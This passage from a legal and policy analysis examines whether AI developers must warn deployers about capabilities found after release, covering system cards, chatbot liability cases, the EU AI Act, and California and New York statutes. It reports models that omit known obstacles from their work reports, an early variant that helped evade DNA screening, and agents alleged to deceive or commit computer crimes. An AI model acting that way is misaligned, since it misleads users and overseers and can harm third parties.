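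A good summary can give a deployer important information in one line. According to Mowshowitz, OpenAI's opening summary for GPT-6.2 states that the new models were more likely than GPT-6 Astra to leave out known obstacles when reporting on their work. An insurer should know this because its chatbot might tell a policyholder that it has filed her claim without mentioning that the database rejected one of her documents. The insurer could guard against this by having ordinary software check the claim's status before the chatbot replies. OpenAI disclosed this propensity at release, so it is not latent, but a notice about a later discovery could be just as brief.

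There is some indirect evidence that people respond to cards. Liang and colleagues added detailed cards to 42 popular models that had sparse cards or none, and found a moderate association with higher weekly downloads. This suggests that a card can influence which model people choose, but it doesn't show that they read the limitations section. A longer card could make a model look more trustworthy even to people who never read it. The longer cards in *Learning From the Best* are even weaker evidence, since developers may put more work into models that are already popular.

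Developers of hosted models could measure whether customers act on system cards. A developer could add a precaution to its card, such as requiring human approval before a model runs code, and email the same precaution to customers a month later. Where its privacy terms allow, it could then count how many customers changed their settings after each step. Smalley and colleagues used a similar method for cisapride, comparing prescriptions before and after the stronger warning. If few customers changed their settings after the card and many did after the email, developers would have a strong reason to stop relying on cards for warnings.

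The answer would also matter in court, because a developer that relied on *Webb* would have a weak case against a regional insurer if the finding appeared on page 240 of a card or in a revision the developer never announced.

### What cards do for everyone else

Cards may be worth publishing even if few deployers read them. Regulators can use them to see what a developer tested, and researchers can compare developers or look for mistakes. Abraham and Bucknall compiled more than 270 pieces of evidence from system cards, model cards and other public documents, so their criticism of developers' documentation depended on its being public. They also note that xAI used its Grok 4.1 card to correct an error in its earlier reporting.

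Publication may also change how developers behave. Raman and colleagues, writing about fairness, point out that companies have occasionally changed their models after well-publicised audits. They argue that deployers should also disclose information, since deployers are closer to the people affected. This argument also applies to latent capabilities, because deployers may be the first to see them.

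Outside testing can help deployers even before they read a system card. SecureBio's *GPT-6.2 Astra Pre-Release Testing Report* (2026) describes how the non-profit received early access to the model on 26 October and sent OpenAI preliminary findings four days later. With OpenAI's separate biological filters switched off, an early variant rarely refused requests for help evading the screening meant to stop people from ordering dangerous DNA. OpenAI then supplied an updated variant that refused every such request. Variants with the full safeguards had refused throughout, so ordinary users were probably never exposed, but the fix gave the released model a second layer of protection.

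Even an expert reader may struggle to check a developer's conclusions. *How Frontier AI Labs Present Safety Claims* proposes that an outsider should be able to follow the reasoning from a measured behaviour to a claim about safety, then to the safeguards, and finally to the remaining risk. If a step is missing, the reader has only "a summary of institutional judgement". Developers may have good reason to omit some steps, as the GPT-6 Astra card illustrates. OpenAI reported the flaws the model had found in software to the software's maintainers, but withheld the product names and technical details from the public. It also kept a fuller report on its safeguards private because parts of it could help attackers.

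A trusted outsider with access to private evidence can partly make up for such omissions. On 5 November 2026, the evaluation group METR, which had access to internal data, published an assessment of how quickly AI was speeding up research at Anthropic. It estimated that Anthropic's models were improving on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as they had between March 2024 and October 2025, and attributed most of the speed-up to AI's help with the research. In a separate review, METR found that Anthropic's August risk report had understated this acceleration. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR considered most informative, because that evidence could help other developers move faster.

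Because Anthropic had put its assessment in writing, METR could compare it with the internal data and identified the understatement within about three months. But readers who saw only the August report could not detect the problem, and readers of the redacted assessment have to trust METR's judgement about evidence they can't examine. A deployer reading a system card is in the same position, and it usually has no outside reviewer to check the parts that matter to its product.

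## How courts and statutes apply warning duties to AI models

A developer does not necessarily break the law when its card leaves out something a deployer needed to know. US courts have started to apply product liability to chatbots, and the European Union, California and New York have passed statutes that require developers to publish or report certain facts. So far the lawsuits have come from users, their families and state governments, and most of the mandatory reports go to regulators.

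### Whether an AI app is a product

When Megan Garcia sued Character Technologies and Google over her son's death, the defendants argued that product liability did not apply because the Character A.I. app was a service. In *Garcia v. Character Technologies* (2025), a federal court in Florida partly rejected that argument. Florida follows an older Restatement that lists a car, a water heater and a chair as examples of products but doesn't define the term. Courts generally don't treat ideas or words as products. But in 2022 a Florida trial court held that the Lyft app was a product, in a case where the app had allegedly distracted a driver who then hit someone.

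The *Garcia* court followed the same approach. It treated Character A.I. as a product where the claims arose from defects in the app, but not where they arose from ideas or expressions within it. Garcia had complained about both content (the sexual conversations and the remarks about suicide) and design choices (the missing age check, the lack of a way to report problems and the characters' human mannerisms). The court reasoned that the harmful conversations were possible only because of the alleged design defects.

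Hacking by a model fits this definition of a product more easily than conversation does. If the insurer's chatbot breaks into the claims database, the harm comes from what the software did rather than from an idea it expressed. The case is harder if the chatbot only explains to a customer how to carry out the attack, because the harm then depends on words. The court also declined to decide, at that early stage, whether a model's output counts as speech under the First Amendment.

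Garcia also had to show that the defendants owed her son a duty of care. Under Florida law, a company owes one if it creates a foreseeable risk to others and is in a position to control that risk. The court found that her allegations met both conditions, because she claimed the defendants knew about the dangers and released the app anyway. A developer that hosts its own model would have trouble denying that it controls the risk. The developer of an open-weight model could argue that it lost control when people downloaded the files, although it did control the decision to release them.

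On failure to warn, the defendants argued that Garcia had to allege that she habitually monitored her son's technology or read software warnings. The court knew of no authority that required this, and found it enough that she alleged she would have kept her son off the app if she had known the danger. At the same stage of a case, a deployer would presumably need to allege only that it would have removed a tool after a warning. It would have to prove this later, and under Florida law it would lose if it already knew about the risk.

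Of the claims in these cases, those against Google come closest to a dispute about a developer and a deployer. The court noted that Google would not have supplied a component if Character Technologies had merely used technology that Google had made public and that was similar to LaMDA, an earlier Google language model. But Garcia alleged that Google contributed its own intellectual property and AI technology to the app. Under this reasoning, a developer that publishes a paper about a training method has not supplied a component, but one that publishes a model's files probably has.

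The court also let Garcia pursue a claim that Google had aided and abetted Character Technologies' wrongdoing. That claim requires *actual* knowledge, not just that Google should have known. Garcia relied on internal Google reports about the dangers of Google's own models, and the court found it plausible that these reports gave Google knowledge of the defect in the app. A developer's test results could similarly support a claim that it knew of a defect in a deployer's product.

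No jury heard the evidence in Garcia's case. In July 2025 the court refused to let the defendants appeal early (McWaters and Stubblefield, *AI-Based Technologies and Products Liability Law*, 2026). Google and Character.AI agreed in principle in January 2026 to settle several such cases (Nolan, *Google and Character.AI agree to settle lawsuits over teen suicides*, 2026). The court then dismissed Garcia's case and gave the parties 90 days to complete the settlement or ask to reopen it (JURIST, *Google and Character.AI agree to settle lawsuit linked to teen suicide*, 2026).

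*Garcia* is one trial court's ruling on unproven allegations, and no other court has to follow it. Goldman, in *Addiction Lawsuit Against Character AI Can Proceed*, warns that such early wins may give claimants false hope about how their cases will end. But the ruling shows that a failure-to-warn claim about an AI product can survive a motion to dismiss, after which defendants often start to consider settling.

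### The cases against OpenAI

In *Raine v. OpenAI*, the parents of a teenager who died by suicide sued OpenAI in San Francisco. They argue that ChatGPT is a product and failed to perform as safely as an ordinary customer would expect, according to *AI Companies Could Be Liable for Violence Inspired by Their Chatbots* (2026). *Raine* is now one of the Superior Court of California's *ChatGPT Product Liability Cases* (2026), which one judge will manage together. MLex's *OpenAI wrongful death lawsuits coordinated in California state court* (2026) reports that on 3 February 2026 a judge granted the request to coordinate 12 cases and paused them until a trial judge could take over.

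Mondaq's *How Generative AI Cos. Can Navigate Product Liability Claims*, apparently written soon afterwards, notes that the court in *Raine* had not yet decided whether OpenAI owed a duty, whether ChatGPT was defective or whether it caused the death. A court can call a set of lawsuits "product liability cases" because that is what the claimants allege, so the group's title is little evidence of the outcome.

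A user's later complaint in California, Tech Justice Law's *Michael Lines v. OpenAI Complaint* (2026), includes two failure-to-warn claims, one in strict liability and one in negligence.

A federal court may rule on failure to warn before the state courts do. The estate of Stein-Erik Soelberg, who killed his mother and then himself, alleges that ChatGPT contributed to his suicide and that OpenAI failed to warn of the risks. OpenAI wanted the federal case to wait for a state lawsuit about the mother's death. Daily Journal's *OpenAI federal wrongful death suit over chatbot role won't be halted* (2026) reports that Judge Seeborg refused to pause the case on 13 April 2026 because he doubted that the state case would settle every issue in the federal one.

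In a case about the April 2025 shooting at Florida State University, a woman alleges that OpenAI's ChatGPT encouraged the gunman. According to Law360's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not Liable For FSU Shooter's Crimes*, OpenAI asked a federal court in September 2026 to dismiss the case, arguing that it could not have known what the gunman was planning and had no duty to give a warning that could have prevented the shooting.

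A ruling for OpenAI on that point would not necessarily help a developer that kept quiet about a latent capability. OpenAI says it could not have known what one user intended to do, but a notice to deployers would cover what the model can do for anyone, which the developer may know from its own tests. Courts have long been reluctant to make companies warn about other people's plans, but much more willing to make suppliers warn about their own products.

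State governments have taken a different approach. On 14 October 2026, the attorneys general of eight states filed separate but coordinated lawsuits against OpenAI. They mainly accuse the company of advertising its products as safe when they were harmful, especially to children (Bernard and Hendrix, *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI*, 2026). They also accuse it of collecting children's data without proper consent. Florida had filed a similar case in June. Oregon followed in November, seeking at least $2 billion and stronger safeguards (OPB, *Oregon AG sues OpenAI, claims company knowingly endangers teens*, 2026).

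One part of the October complaints comes close to addressing latent capabilities and propensities. The states allege that OpenAI's agents may commit computer crimes or deceive people against their users' wishes, citing the company's admissions about an incident involving Hugging Face. Iowa added a separate claim about how OpenAI tests autonomous agents. If a state can win by showing that a developer's public statements were misleading, it may not need to prove a duty to warn. A developer that finds a dangerous capability and leaves an outdated safety claim on its website would be exposed to this kind of lawsuit.

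### No deployer has tested the duty

No deployer in these cases sued the company that trained its model. Google's position in *Garcia* resembled a developer's, but the claimant was a user's mother, and she also sued Character Technologies. McWaters and Stubblefield also list *Fernihough v. Acclarent*, a personal injury case about a medical device. A business that builds AI into its product is more likely to be a defendant than a claimant in a case like that.

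No court has decided whether section 10's post-sale duty to warn applies to a general AI model. Deployers have good reasons not to sue in tort. Besides the economic loss rule, a deployer's contract may limit what it can recover or require private arbitration, and some disputes may end in a refund or a confidential settlement. The absence of reported cases therefore doesn't show that developers always tell deployers what they need to know.

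### What the AI Act requires developers to tell deployers

The EU's AI Act gives some deployers a right to information before any harm occurs. Under Article 53(1)(b), the developer of a general model must prepare information for firms that intend to build the model into an AI system, and must keep that information current and available to them. The information must give them "a good understanding of the capabilities and limitations" of the model and allow them to meet their own duties under the Act.

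Annex XII sets out the minimum contents, which include the model's intended tasks, the developer's acceptable use policy, the release date, how the model interacts with outside software, its architecture and size, the formats it accepts, its licence, the tools needed to integrate it, and some facts about the training data. The list does not mention tests for dangerous capabilities. Developers of the most capable models must document their test results under Annex XI, but that documentation is for regulators.

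A developer could therefore complete every item in Annex XII without mentioning that its model can break into claims software. It would still have trouble meeting the general requirement, because an insurer that doesn't know about this ability doesn't have a good understanding of the model.

The duty to keep the information current seems to cover a discovery about an unchanged model, though this is less clear. Article 53(1)(b) is meant to help firms understand the model, and a description that the developer now knows to be wrong does not do that, even if the model has not changed. Developers could argue that they need to update their documents only when the model changes. The Transparency chapter of the EU's voluntary Code of Practice gives this narrower reading some support, since it commits developers to recording "relevant changes", including those in new versions.

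Even on the broader reading, the developer only has to make the information available, which it might do by editing a web page. Article 53 sets no deadline and does not require an email to existing customers. The code commits developers who follow it to answering a request for further necessary information within 14 days, except in exceptional circumstances. But the insurer can't ask about a discovery it hasn't heard of. It could ask every three months whether the developer has learned anything new about the model, although few deployers are likely to do so.

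Article 53(1)(b) also leaves out many businesses. The insurer qualifies because it builds its own chatbot, but a rival that buys a finished chatbot from a software company does not qualify and has to rely on that company to pass the information on. Developers can also withhold trade secrets. A developer that releases a model's files under a free and open-source licence is exempt unless the model is capable enough to pose what the Act calls "systemic risk", so deployers of smaller open-weight models have no right to this information.

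A deployer that changes a model enough may become responsible for documenting it, because the AI Act treats some fine-tuned models as new ones. Williams and colleagues note that the AI Office, the part of the European Commission that supervises general models, expects this rule to apply to very few firms. An insurer that fine-tunes a model on a few hundred letters will almost certainly still be receiving information about the model, not responsible for providing it.

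The EU amended the Act in June 2026 through the Digital Omnibus package. According to Gardhouse, Oueslati and Kolt (2026), in *Regulating AI Agents*, the package postponed the rules for "high-risk" AI systems to December 2027 or August 2028, depending on the type of system. It also made Article 25(2) more specific about what the original provider must do when a firm adapts a general-purpose system for a high-risk use. The provider must tell the firm about the system's known limitations and failure modes, share enough technical documentation for the firm to check its compliance, and give it targeted access for testing.

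Suppose the insurer adapts a general chatbot to help price health insurance, which is one of the Act's high-risk uses. Under the amended Article 25(2), the chatbot's original provider would have to tell the insurer about a known tendency to look for security flaws. This is the clearest duty in the Act to tell a particular company about a particular weakness. But it applies to AI systems, which are finished applications, and does not cover every model sold as a component. It also does not apply if the original provider has "clearly specified" that nobody should adapt the system for high-risk use, and a cautious provider may put this in its terms.

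Such a statement may not protect the provider in other ways. Gardhouse and colleagues describe draft guidelines from May 2026 under which a general-purpose system can itself count as high-risk despite terms of service that exclude high-risk uses, if the provider's other materials indicate that those uses are feasible and foreseeable. For example, a company that advertises its chatbot to health insurers could not avoid the rules just by excluding high-risk uses in its contract.

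### What the regulator learns that deployers do not

Article 55 also requires developers of models with systemic risk to test their models, reduce the risks, protect the models from theft, and report serious incidents to the AI Office "without undue delay". Under the Code of Practice, this means within 2 to 15 days, with the shortest deadline for serious disruption of critical infrastructure. An incident must have led to death, serious damage or another grave harm, so the reporting duty does not cover a capability that a researcher has demonstrated only in a test.

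The code is more helpful on discoveries. Gardhouse and colleagues explain that developers who follow the code must test a model to draw out what it can do in practice, including with tools and scaffolds. They must always assess four risks: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; loss of control; cyber attacks; and harmful manipulation. They must also keep monitoring the model after release and restrict it if the risk becomes unacceptable.

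These developers give the AI Office a report explaining why a model's risks are acceptable. Under the code's Safety and Security chapter, they must revise the report if they have reasonable grounds to believe that new information has materially undermined the explanation. They then have five business days to share the revised version. If a developer had argued that its model could not break into well-protected company networks and then found that it could, the developer would almost certainly have to revise the report.

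The AI Office could therefore learn about the capability within days or weeks, while the insurer has to wait for the developer to update its Annex XII information. The code requires a public summary only where one is needed to assess or reduce systemic risks. It seems wrong for the insurer to find out later, since it could remove the danger in an afternoon by switching off one tool. The risk of helping attackers is a reason to give deployers less detail, but not to withhold the warning altogether.

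The Commission gained the power to enforce the rules on general models on 2 August 2026. It can require a developer to restrict or withdraw a model, and can fine the developer up to 3 per cent of its worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. Developers have until August 2027 to bring models released before August 2025 into compliance. The Commission has had its enforcement powers for only four months, so it has had little time to establish what "up to date" requires of a developer that discovers something new about its model.

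### The revised Product Liability Directive

The EU's revised Product Liability Directive covers products that reach the market after 9 December 2026. It compensates people for harm and contains no separate duty to notify anyone, but it gives developers a strong reason to act on later discoveries. It expressly treats software as a product, including AI systems and software that people use over the internet. It also covers components, so an injured person can sue the maker of a defective model as well as the company that built it into a chatbot.

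Under the old rules, a manufacturer could defend itself by showing that a defect probably did not exist when it put the product into circulation. The revised directive removes that defence for some defects that arise while the product is still under the manufacturer's control. These include defects caused by software, an update or the lack of an update needed for safety. A manufacturer has control if, among other things, it can supply updates itself, as the developer of a hosted model clearly can.

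The directive makes a similar change for dangers nobody could have discovered. A manufacturer normally escapes liability if scientific and technical knowledge at the time of sale could not have revealed the defect. If the product is still under the manufacturer's control, knowledge gained after the sale now counts too. Suppose a developer releases a hosted model in January 2027, a researcher shows in July that it can break into claims software, and a criminal uses the insurer's chatbot to find and attack the witness in October. The developer could not defend itself by showing only that the capability was undiscoverable in January.

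The witness would still have to prove that the model was defective, meaning it lacked the safety people are entitled to expect. Courts must consider the product's instructions, its foreseeable uses and any later safety measures, so prompt notice to the insurer could help the developer. Notice might not be enough if the developer could also have fixed the problem with an update.

The directive makes the developer's knowledge easier to examine. A claimant with a plausible case can ask the court to order the developer to disclose relevant evidence, such as test results. If the developer refuses, the court must presume that the product was defective, although the developer can try to rebut this presumption. A court can also presume a defect when the technology is so complex that the claimant would find it excessively difficult to prove one.

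The directive compensates only individuals, so the insurer itself gets nothing from it. It covers death, physical and medically recognised psychological injury, damage to private property, and the loss of data that the owner does not use for professional purposes. It does not cover the insurer's deleted claims records. The directive may also add to the insurer's costs, since a company that builds a chatbot and sells or supplies it can be liable as a manufacturer.

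The directive exempts free and open-source software developed or supplied outside a commercial activity, but a business that builds such software into a commercial product can be liable for defects the software causes. A developer that makes money from its open-weight model doesn't get the exemption. However, the developer may lose control of a copy once someone else downloads it and can no longer receive updates, which would bring back the defences tied to the time of release.

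### California and New York

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, applies to developers that train models with more than 10²⁶ computing operations. Those with annual revenue above $500 million must also publish a framework explaining how they handle catastrophic risks, review it every year, and publish any material change within 30 days.

All covered developers must also publish a transparency report when they release a new frontier model or a substantially modified version of an existing one. The report gives the model's intended uses and any restrictions on its use. Larger developers must also summarize their assessments of catastrophic risk. The insurer can read this report, but a developer that discovers something about an unchanged model does not have to publish a new one.

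SB 53 also requires developers to report "critical safety incidents" to California's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days of discovering them. If there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury, the developer has 24 hours to tell an appropriate authority. Four kinds of event count as critical safety incidents:

1. Theft of, tampering with or unauthorised access to a model's files that leads to death or injury.
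2. Harm from a catastrophic risk that has come about.
3. Loss of control over a model that causes death or injury.
4. A model's use of deception to get around its developer's controls, outside a test designed to provoke this, in a way that shows a materially greater catastrophic risk.

Only the fourth could cover some propensities that a developer discovers before anyone is hurt, because the others require harm. Under the statute, a catastrophic risk must also involve more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, from a single incident. A chatbot that emptied one regional insurer's database would probably fall far below those thresholds.

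New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. Amendments brought it close to SB 53, so it applies to developers of a similar size and also requires them to publish a safety framework. The main difference is that developers must report safety incidents to the state faster, within 72 hours. The state can fine a developer up to $1 million for a first violation and up to $3 million for later ones.

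Neither statute requires a developer to tell deployers about a capability it finds after release. A deployer may learn of one indirectly if the developer changes its published framework or the state releases a summary of incidents. These laws aim to prevent catastrophes, so reporting to a government that can coordinate a response makes sense. They were not designed to protect a business from smaller losses that it could prevent by changing its own product.

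### Federal proposals and a model state law

Congress could replace this mixture with a single rule. The AI LEAD Act, which Senators Dick Durbin and Josh Hawley introduced in September 2025, would treat AI systems as products and create federal claims for defective design and failure to warn. It would also restrict contract terms that limit developers' liability to deployers. States could still pass stronger protections.

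Other federal proposals would weaken state law. In July 2025 the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove a moratorium on state AI laws from a budget bill. In December 2025 President Trump signed an executive order that set up a task force to challenge state AI laws in court and called for national legislation to override many of them. An executive order can't repeal a state statute, so developers still have to comply with SB 53 unless a court or Congress decides otherwise.

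In July 2026 the Future of Life Institute published a model bill for state legislatures, Tsalidis's *Frontier AI Product Liability Act*. The bill would treat frontier models as products, even when customers access them as a service, and their developers as manufacturers. It has no legal force unless a state adopts it, but it is the only one of these texts to include deployers among those a developer must adequately warn.

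Under the model bill, a model may be defective if the developer knew or should have known of a risk and did not give warnings adequate to help "downstream distributors, deployers, and end users" avoid the harm. Others in the supply chain have the same duty, so a cloud host that failed to act on a notice could also be liable. Courts would also consider whether the developer monitored the model after release, had a way to receive reports of near misses, and documented known limits in a form that deployers could use.

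Several of the bill's provisions suit latent capabilities well. A developer could not defend itself by showing that its model had acted unexpectedly. Ordinary fine-tuning and prompting by a deployer would not shift responsibility away from the developer. The bill would apply to any harm that occurred after it took effect, however old the model was. Developers would have to keep test results and incident reports for at least six years, and a court could draw conclusions against a developer that failed to produce them.

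The bill sets no deadline or delivery method for warnings. It also doesn't define "harm", so a court might still apply the economic loss rule to an insurer that lost only money. The bill could cost deployers a lot, because it makes companies in the supply chain jointly liable for harm they helped to cause. If a court ordered $1 million in damages and the developer could not pay, the insurer might have to pay the full amount even if it was only 20 per cent responsible.

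### What commercial terms promise

If no statute clearly protects a deployer, it depends on its contract. Tsalidis's model bill includes a finding that frontier developers routinely use business contracts to disclaim liability and pass it to companies with little ability to test the model. The finding comes from an advocacy group and the bill cites no evidence for it, but the largest developers' standard terms broadly fit this description.

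OpenAI's business terms of November 2023 provided the service "as is" and limited the company's total liability to what the customer had paid in the previous 12 months. They also required customers to cover OpenAI's costs if an outsider sued over an application the customer had built. Anthropic and Google Cloud have used similar limits based on 12 months of fees. An insurer that pays $10,000 a month could therefore recover at most $120,000, or 4 per cent of its loss if a data breach cost it $3 million.

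Developers mostly promise notice of changes to the service. Google Cloud has promised in its standard terms to give 12 months' notice before discontinuing a service, and Anthropic has promised at least 60 days before retiring a publicly released model. These promises give deployers time to switch models, but they don't cover discoveries about a model that remains available. In 2025, none of the three companies promised in its standard terms to tell customers about a newly found capability.

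These limits bind the deployer but not third parties its product may harm. The witness never agreed to OpenAI's terms, and the revised Product Liability Directive prevents manufacturers from using a contract to escape liability to an injured person. The model bill would go further by voiding clauses that make deployers cover a developer's liability, waive claims, or fix in advance where a deployer can sue. Until a state adopts a similar law, a deployer that wants prompt notice of new findings has to negotiate for it.

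### The main duties compared

| Law | Trigger | Recipient | Deadline | Does it cover a capability found later? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI Act, Article 53(1)(b) | A general model on the EU market | Firms that build it into AI systems | None; the code allows 14 days to answer a request | Probably, through the duty to keep information current |
| AI Act, Article 25(2), as amended | A firm adapts a system for high-risk use | That firm | None | Yes, if it is a known limitation or failure mode |
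| AI Act, Article 55 | A serious incident | AI Office and, where appropriate, national authorities | No undue delay; 2 to 15 days under the code | Only after serious harm |
| Code of Practice (voluntary) | New grounds to doubt that risks are acceptable | AI Office | A reasonable time to revise the report, then 5 business days to share it | Yes, if it affects systemic risk |
| Revised Product Liability Directive | Harm from a defective product | No notice; the injured person receives compensation | None | Yes, while the developer controls the model |
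| California's SB 53 | A new or substantially modified model; a critical safety incident | The public; state authorities | At release; 15 days, or 24 hours if lives are at risk | Usually not |
| New York's RAISE Act (from January 2027) | A safety incident | State authorities | 72 hours | Usually not |
| Future of Life Institute model bill (proposal) | A risk the developer knew or should have known about | Distributors, deployers and end users | None | Yes |

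## Why liability can discourage testing and disclosure

A duty to warn usually depends on what a developer knows or should know about its model, so a developer may decide it is safer not to find out. Ramakrishnan considers this a serious weakness of tort law for governing AI. The leading developers have most of the expertise needed to discover dangerous capabilities, and the threat of lawsuits may discourage them from looking.

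### How a test result becomes evidence

Suppose a developer is considering a week of tests to see whether a model it has already released can break into insurance claims software. If the model succeeds, the developer will have a dated report. Anyone later harmed by an insurer's chatbot that runs on the model could use that report to show that the model could cause the harm and that the developer knew about the danger.

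Knowing about a risk can make a lawsuit much more expensive for a developer. US courts can award punitive damages, on top of compensation, against a company that consciously disregarded a known and substantial risk. A developer that never tested its model for the risk is less exposed to these damages.

A developer that cared only about its own finances would therefore have a reason to skip the test. Follow-up tests, memos and emails to deployers could all be used as evidence in court, so a developer that already had a worrying result would have a reason to stop testing, write little down and tell few people, which would leave its insurer unaware of the problem.

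Bad test results can also hurt sales, so some of the pressure not to test or disclose would exist without tort law. Regulators counter that pressure in other industries, such as cars and chemicals, where they can demand tests, reports or recalls. AI developers face less regulation of this kind, although California and the EU now require some reporting. Ramakrishnan thinks it unwise to assume that AI developers are much more altruistic than other manufacturers, but doesn't claim that they act only out of self-interest.

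Recent lawsuits confirm that claimants will use a developer's own findings against it. Garcia used Google's internal reports, and several states used OpenAI's admissions about the Hugging Face incident. Neither example shows that the developer tested less as a result.

### Chemicals that nobody tested

Wagner (1997), in *Choosing Ignorance in the Manufacture of Toxic Products*, made the same argument about chemicals that may cause cancer or other diseases decades after exposure. A claimant needs scientific research showing that the product can cause her kind of illness, which usually only the manufacturer is well placed to do. If the manufacturer does no research, she has no case, a result Wagner called "immunity for ignorance".

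A manufacturer that tests its products faces a "penalty for knowledge". Some states provide a defence if the testing matched the best science of its day, but others do not. Even where the defence exists, a jury may decide that the testing fell slightly short. The manufacturer then loses the defence, and the claimant can still use the bad test results against it.

Wagner reported that more than 80 per cent of chemicals in commerce had no toxicity research available. Government testing had not filled the gap. By 1987 federal programmes had run animal cancer tests on 308 of the 594 substances that agencies had nominated.

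These figures fit the argument but don't prove it, because testing also costs money and customers rarely reward it. Wagner blamed liability rules only in part, and noted that nobody appeared to have measured their effect on testing. She also limited the argument to delayed harms, since immediate ones are much easier to trace. If an insurer's chatbot empties the insurer's database, the insurer can probably learn what happened from its logs. The argument applies better when a criminal attacks the insurer with a private copy of an open-weight model, because the insurer may never learn which model the criminal used.

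### When a warning counts as evidence of a duty

The Minnesota Supreme Court considered a related problem in *Great Northern*, the ventilator fire case. Its earlier Goodyear decision had treated the company's voluntary warnings as a reason to impose a duty to warn, apparently because a company that thinks a warning is necessary has shown that the danger deserves one.

In *Great Northern*, the court recognised that counting voluntary warnings as evidence of a duty to warn could create a "perverse incentive". A manufacturer might stay silent in the hope that a court would then find it had no duty. Section 10 of the Restatement avoids this problem by leaving voluntary warnings out of the test. A developer in Minnesota can therefore email deployers about a doubtful finding without strengthening the case that it had a duty to warn them.

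But section 10 removes only the penalty for warning. The seller's knowledge still affects its liability, so a developer that tests a model and finds something dangerous faces more liability than one that did not test.

### How much protection ignorance gives

A developer can't rely completely on ignorance, because a court may hold it responsible for what it should have known. But Wagner argued that claimants cannot prove causation without research. She also thought the "should have known" standard was so uncertain that even a careful manufacturer could not be sure it had tested enough.

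The point about causation is less convincing for AI, because tests can be much faster. An animal cancer study took the government six to eight years, whereas a claimant's expert could give an unchanged model a code tool and have results within days. However, the expert would need access to the model, and the developer may have retired it. Ramakrishnan also warns that claimants may struggle to find expert witnesses, because many independent testers used to work for the leading developers, may still own shares in them, and depend on them for access.

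Whether testing pays for the developer depends largely on how much harm a warning would prevent. Let *h* be the chance of harm, *w* the chance that an injured person wins in court, and *D* the average award. If 0 stands for not testing and 1 for testing and then warning deployers, testing lowers the developer's expected liability when

*h*₁ × *w*₁ × *D*₁ < *h*₀ × *w*₀ × *D*₀.

Testing and warning can raise a developer's expected liability even when they reduce expected harm. Suppose a model has a latent capability, and warning deployers would cut the chance of a $10 million loss from 20 to 5 per cent. Suppose also that the developer's test records would raise a claimant's chance of winning from 20 to 60 per cent, and that the risk of punitive damages would raise the average award from $10 million to $15 million. Expected harm would fall from $2 million to $500,000, but expected liability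 would rise from $400,000 to $450,000. If the warning instead cut the chance of loss to 2 per cent, expected liability would fall to $180,000.

Developers therefore have the least incentive to stay ignorant when deployers can easily fix the problem, as the insurer can by removing a tool. The example also overstates the developer's legal risk, because a jury is unlikely to punish a company that warned people promptly. The risk is greatest for a developer that finds a danger and doesn't disclose it.

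Testing can also help a developer defend itself. In its answer to the complaint in *Raine*, OpenAI cites its tests of GPT-4o before release, including tests related to users' mental health, and the safety scorecard it published. Ramakrishnan found that developers facing claims over dangerous model behaviour have argued that they took reasonable precautions, but found none that argued the behaviour was impossible to predict. A developer with no test records would have trouble arguing that it took reasonable precautions.

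*Catastrophic Liability* goes further, arguing that thorough documentation reduces a responsible developer's liability overall. It cites research in which judges, lawyers and insurers confirmed that good governance records can help reduce nuclear operators' liability. It also argues that documentation and outside checks have made liability more predictable for makers of aviation software. But companies in both industries must meet strict safety rules whatever the courts do, so their experience is weak evidence about how a developer would decide whether to run a voluntary test.

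Rule 407 of the US Federal Rules of Evidence gives developers some protection too. If a company takes a precaution after an injury, and the precaution would have made that injury less likely, the claimant can't use the precaution to prove negligence, a defect or the need for a warning. Suppose the insurer's chatbot reveals the witness's address in February, and the developer sends deployers a notice in March. The witness could not use the notice to prove that the developer should have warned deployers in January.

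The rule has large gaps. It covers only precautions taken after the injury, so it would not apply if the chatbot revealed the address in April. Claimants can still use a precaution as evidence for other purposes, such as showing that it was feasible if the developer denies this. Many federal courts also do not apply the rule to the investigation behind a precaution, so the witness might be able to use the test report even if the court excludes the notice. State courts have their own versions of the rule, and the Supreme Court of California held in 1974 that the state's version does not apply to strict liability claims.

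### Whether strict liability would help

Under strict liability, a developer would gain less by not knowing about a danger, because it would have to pay for the harm anyway. Weil's *Your AI Breaks It?* compares developing frontier AI to blasting with dynamite or keeping a pet tiger, which the law treats as abnormally dangerous activities. People who do these things must pay for the damage even if they took reasonable precautions. Weil's *Tort Law Should Be the Centerpiece of AI Governance* (2024) replies to an article Ramakrishnan co-wrote, which gave tort law a supporting role until regulators could take over. Weil thinks liability deals directly with the central policy problem of frontier AI.

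Weil has since argued that a negligence claim normally requires a precaution that the developer should have taken, but that some dangers come from model behaviour that current science cannot predict or prevent. The claimant also has to show that the missing precaution would have prevented the injury. A claimant who proves that the developer skipped a test must therefore also show that the test would have led the developer to withhold the model or add a safeguard.

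Ramakrishnan replies that releasing a model despite a large risk of unpredictable behaviour can itself be negligent. Courts also relax the rules on causation when claimants would otherwise find it nearly impossible to prove. For example, some courts presume that people would have followed a warning. This answer is reasonable when the developer knew its model might be dangerous, but it helps less when nobody had a particular reason to suspect danger.

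The effect of strict liability on testing is disputed. In the economist Steven Shavell's model, strict liability leads companies to gather the right amount of information about risk, because they will pay for the harm anyway. Wagner objected that the model assumes victims can prove their case without the company's research. In 1981 James Henderson, who later helped draft section 10, warned that strict liability might discourage manufacturers from testing products they had already distributed to see whether they were causing harm.

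Ramakrishnan shares this concern and gives the example of a developer choosing how to release a model. If the developer hosts the model, its logs may contain evidence that a criminal used the model in an attack. If the developer publishes the model's files, the victim may be unable to prove which model was involved, so the riskier release can reduce the developer's liability. Under negligence, a court might hold that choice against the developer, but strict liability removes this deterrent. Even under strict liability, evidence that the developer knew of a danger could lead to punitive damages or larger awards for pain and suffering.

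Strict liability has another weakness when a catastrophe would cost more than the developer owns. Ramakrishnan gives the example of a developer with $5 billion in assets whose model could cause $200 billion of damage. The developer can choose among three safety programmes.

| Programme | Cost | Chance of catastrophe | Developer's expected loss | Total expected damage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Basic | $10 million | 1% | $50 million | $2 billion |
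| Advanced | $50 million | 0.5% | $25 million | $1 billion |
| Comprehensive | $200 million | 0.1% | $5 million | $200 million |

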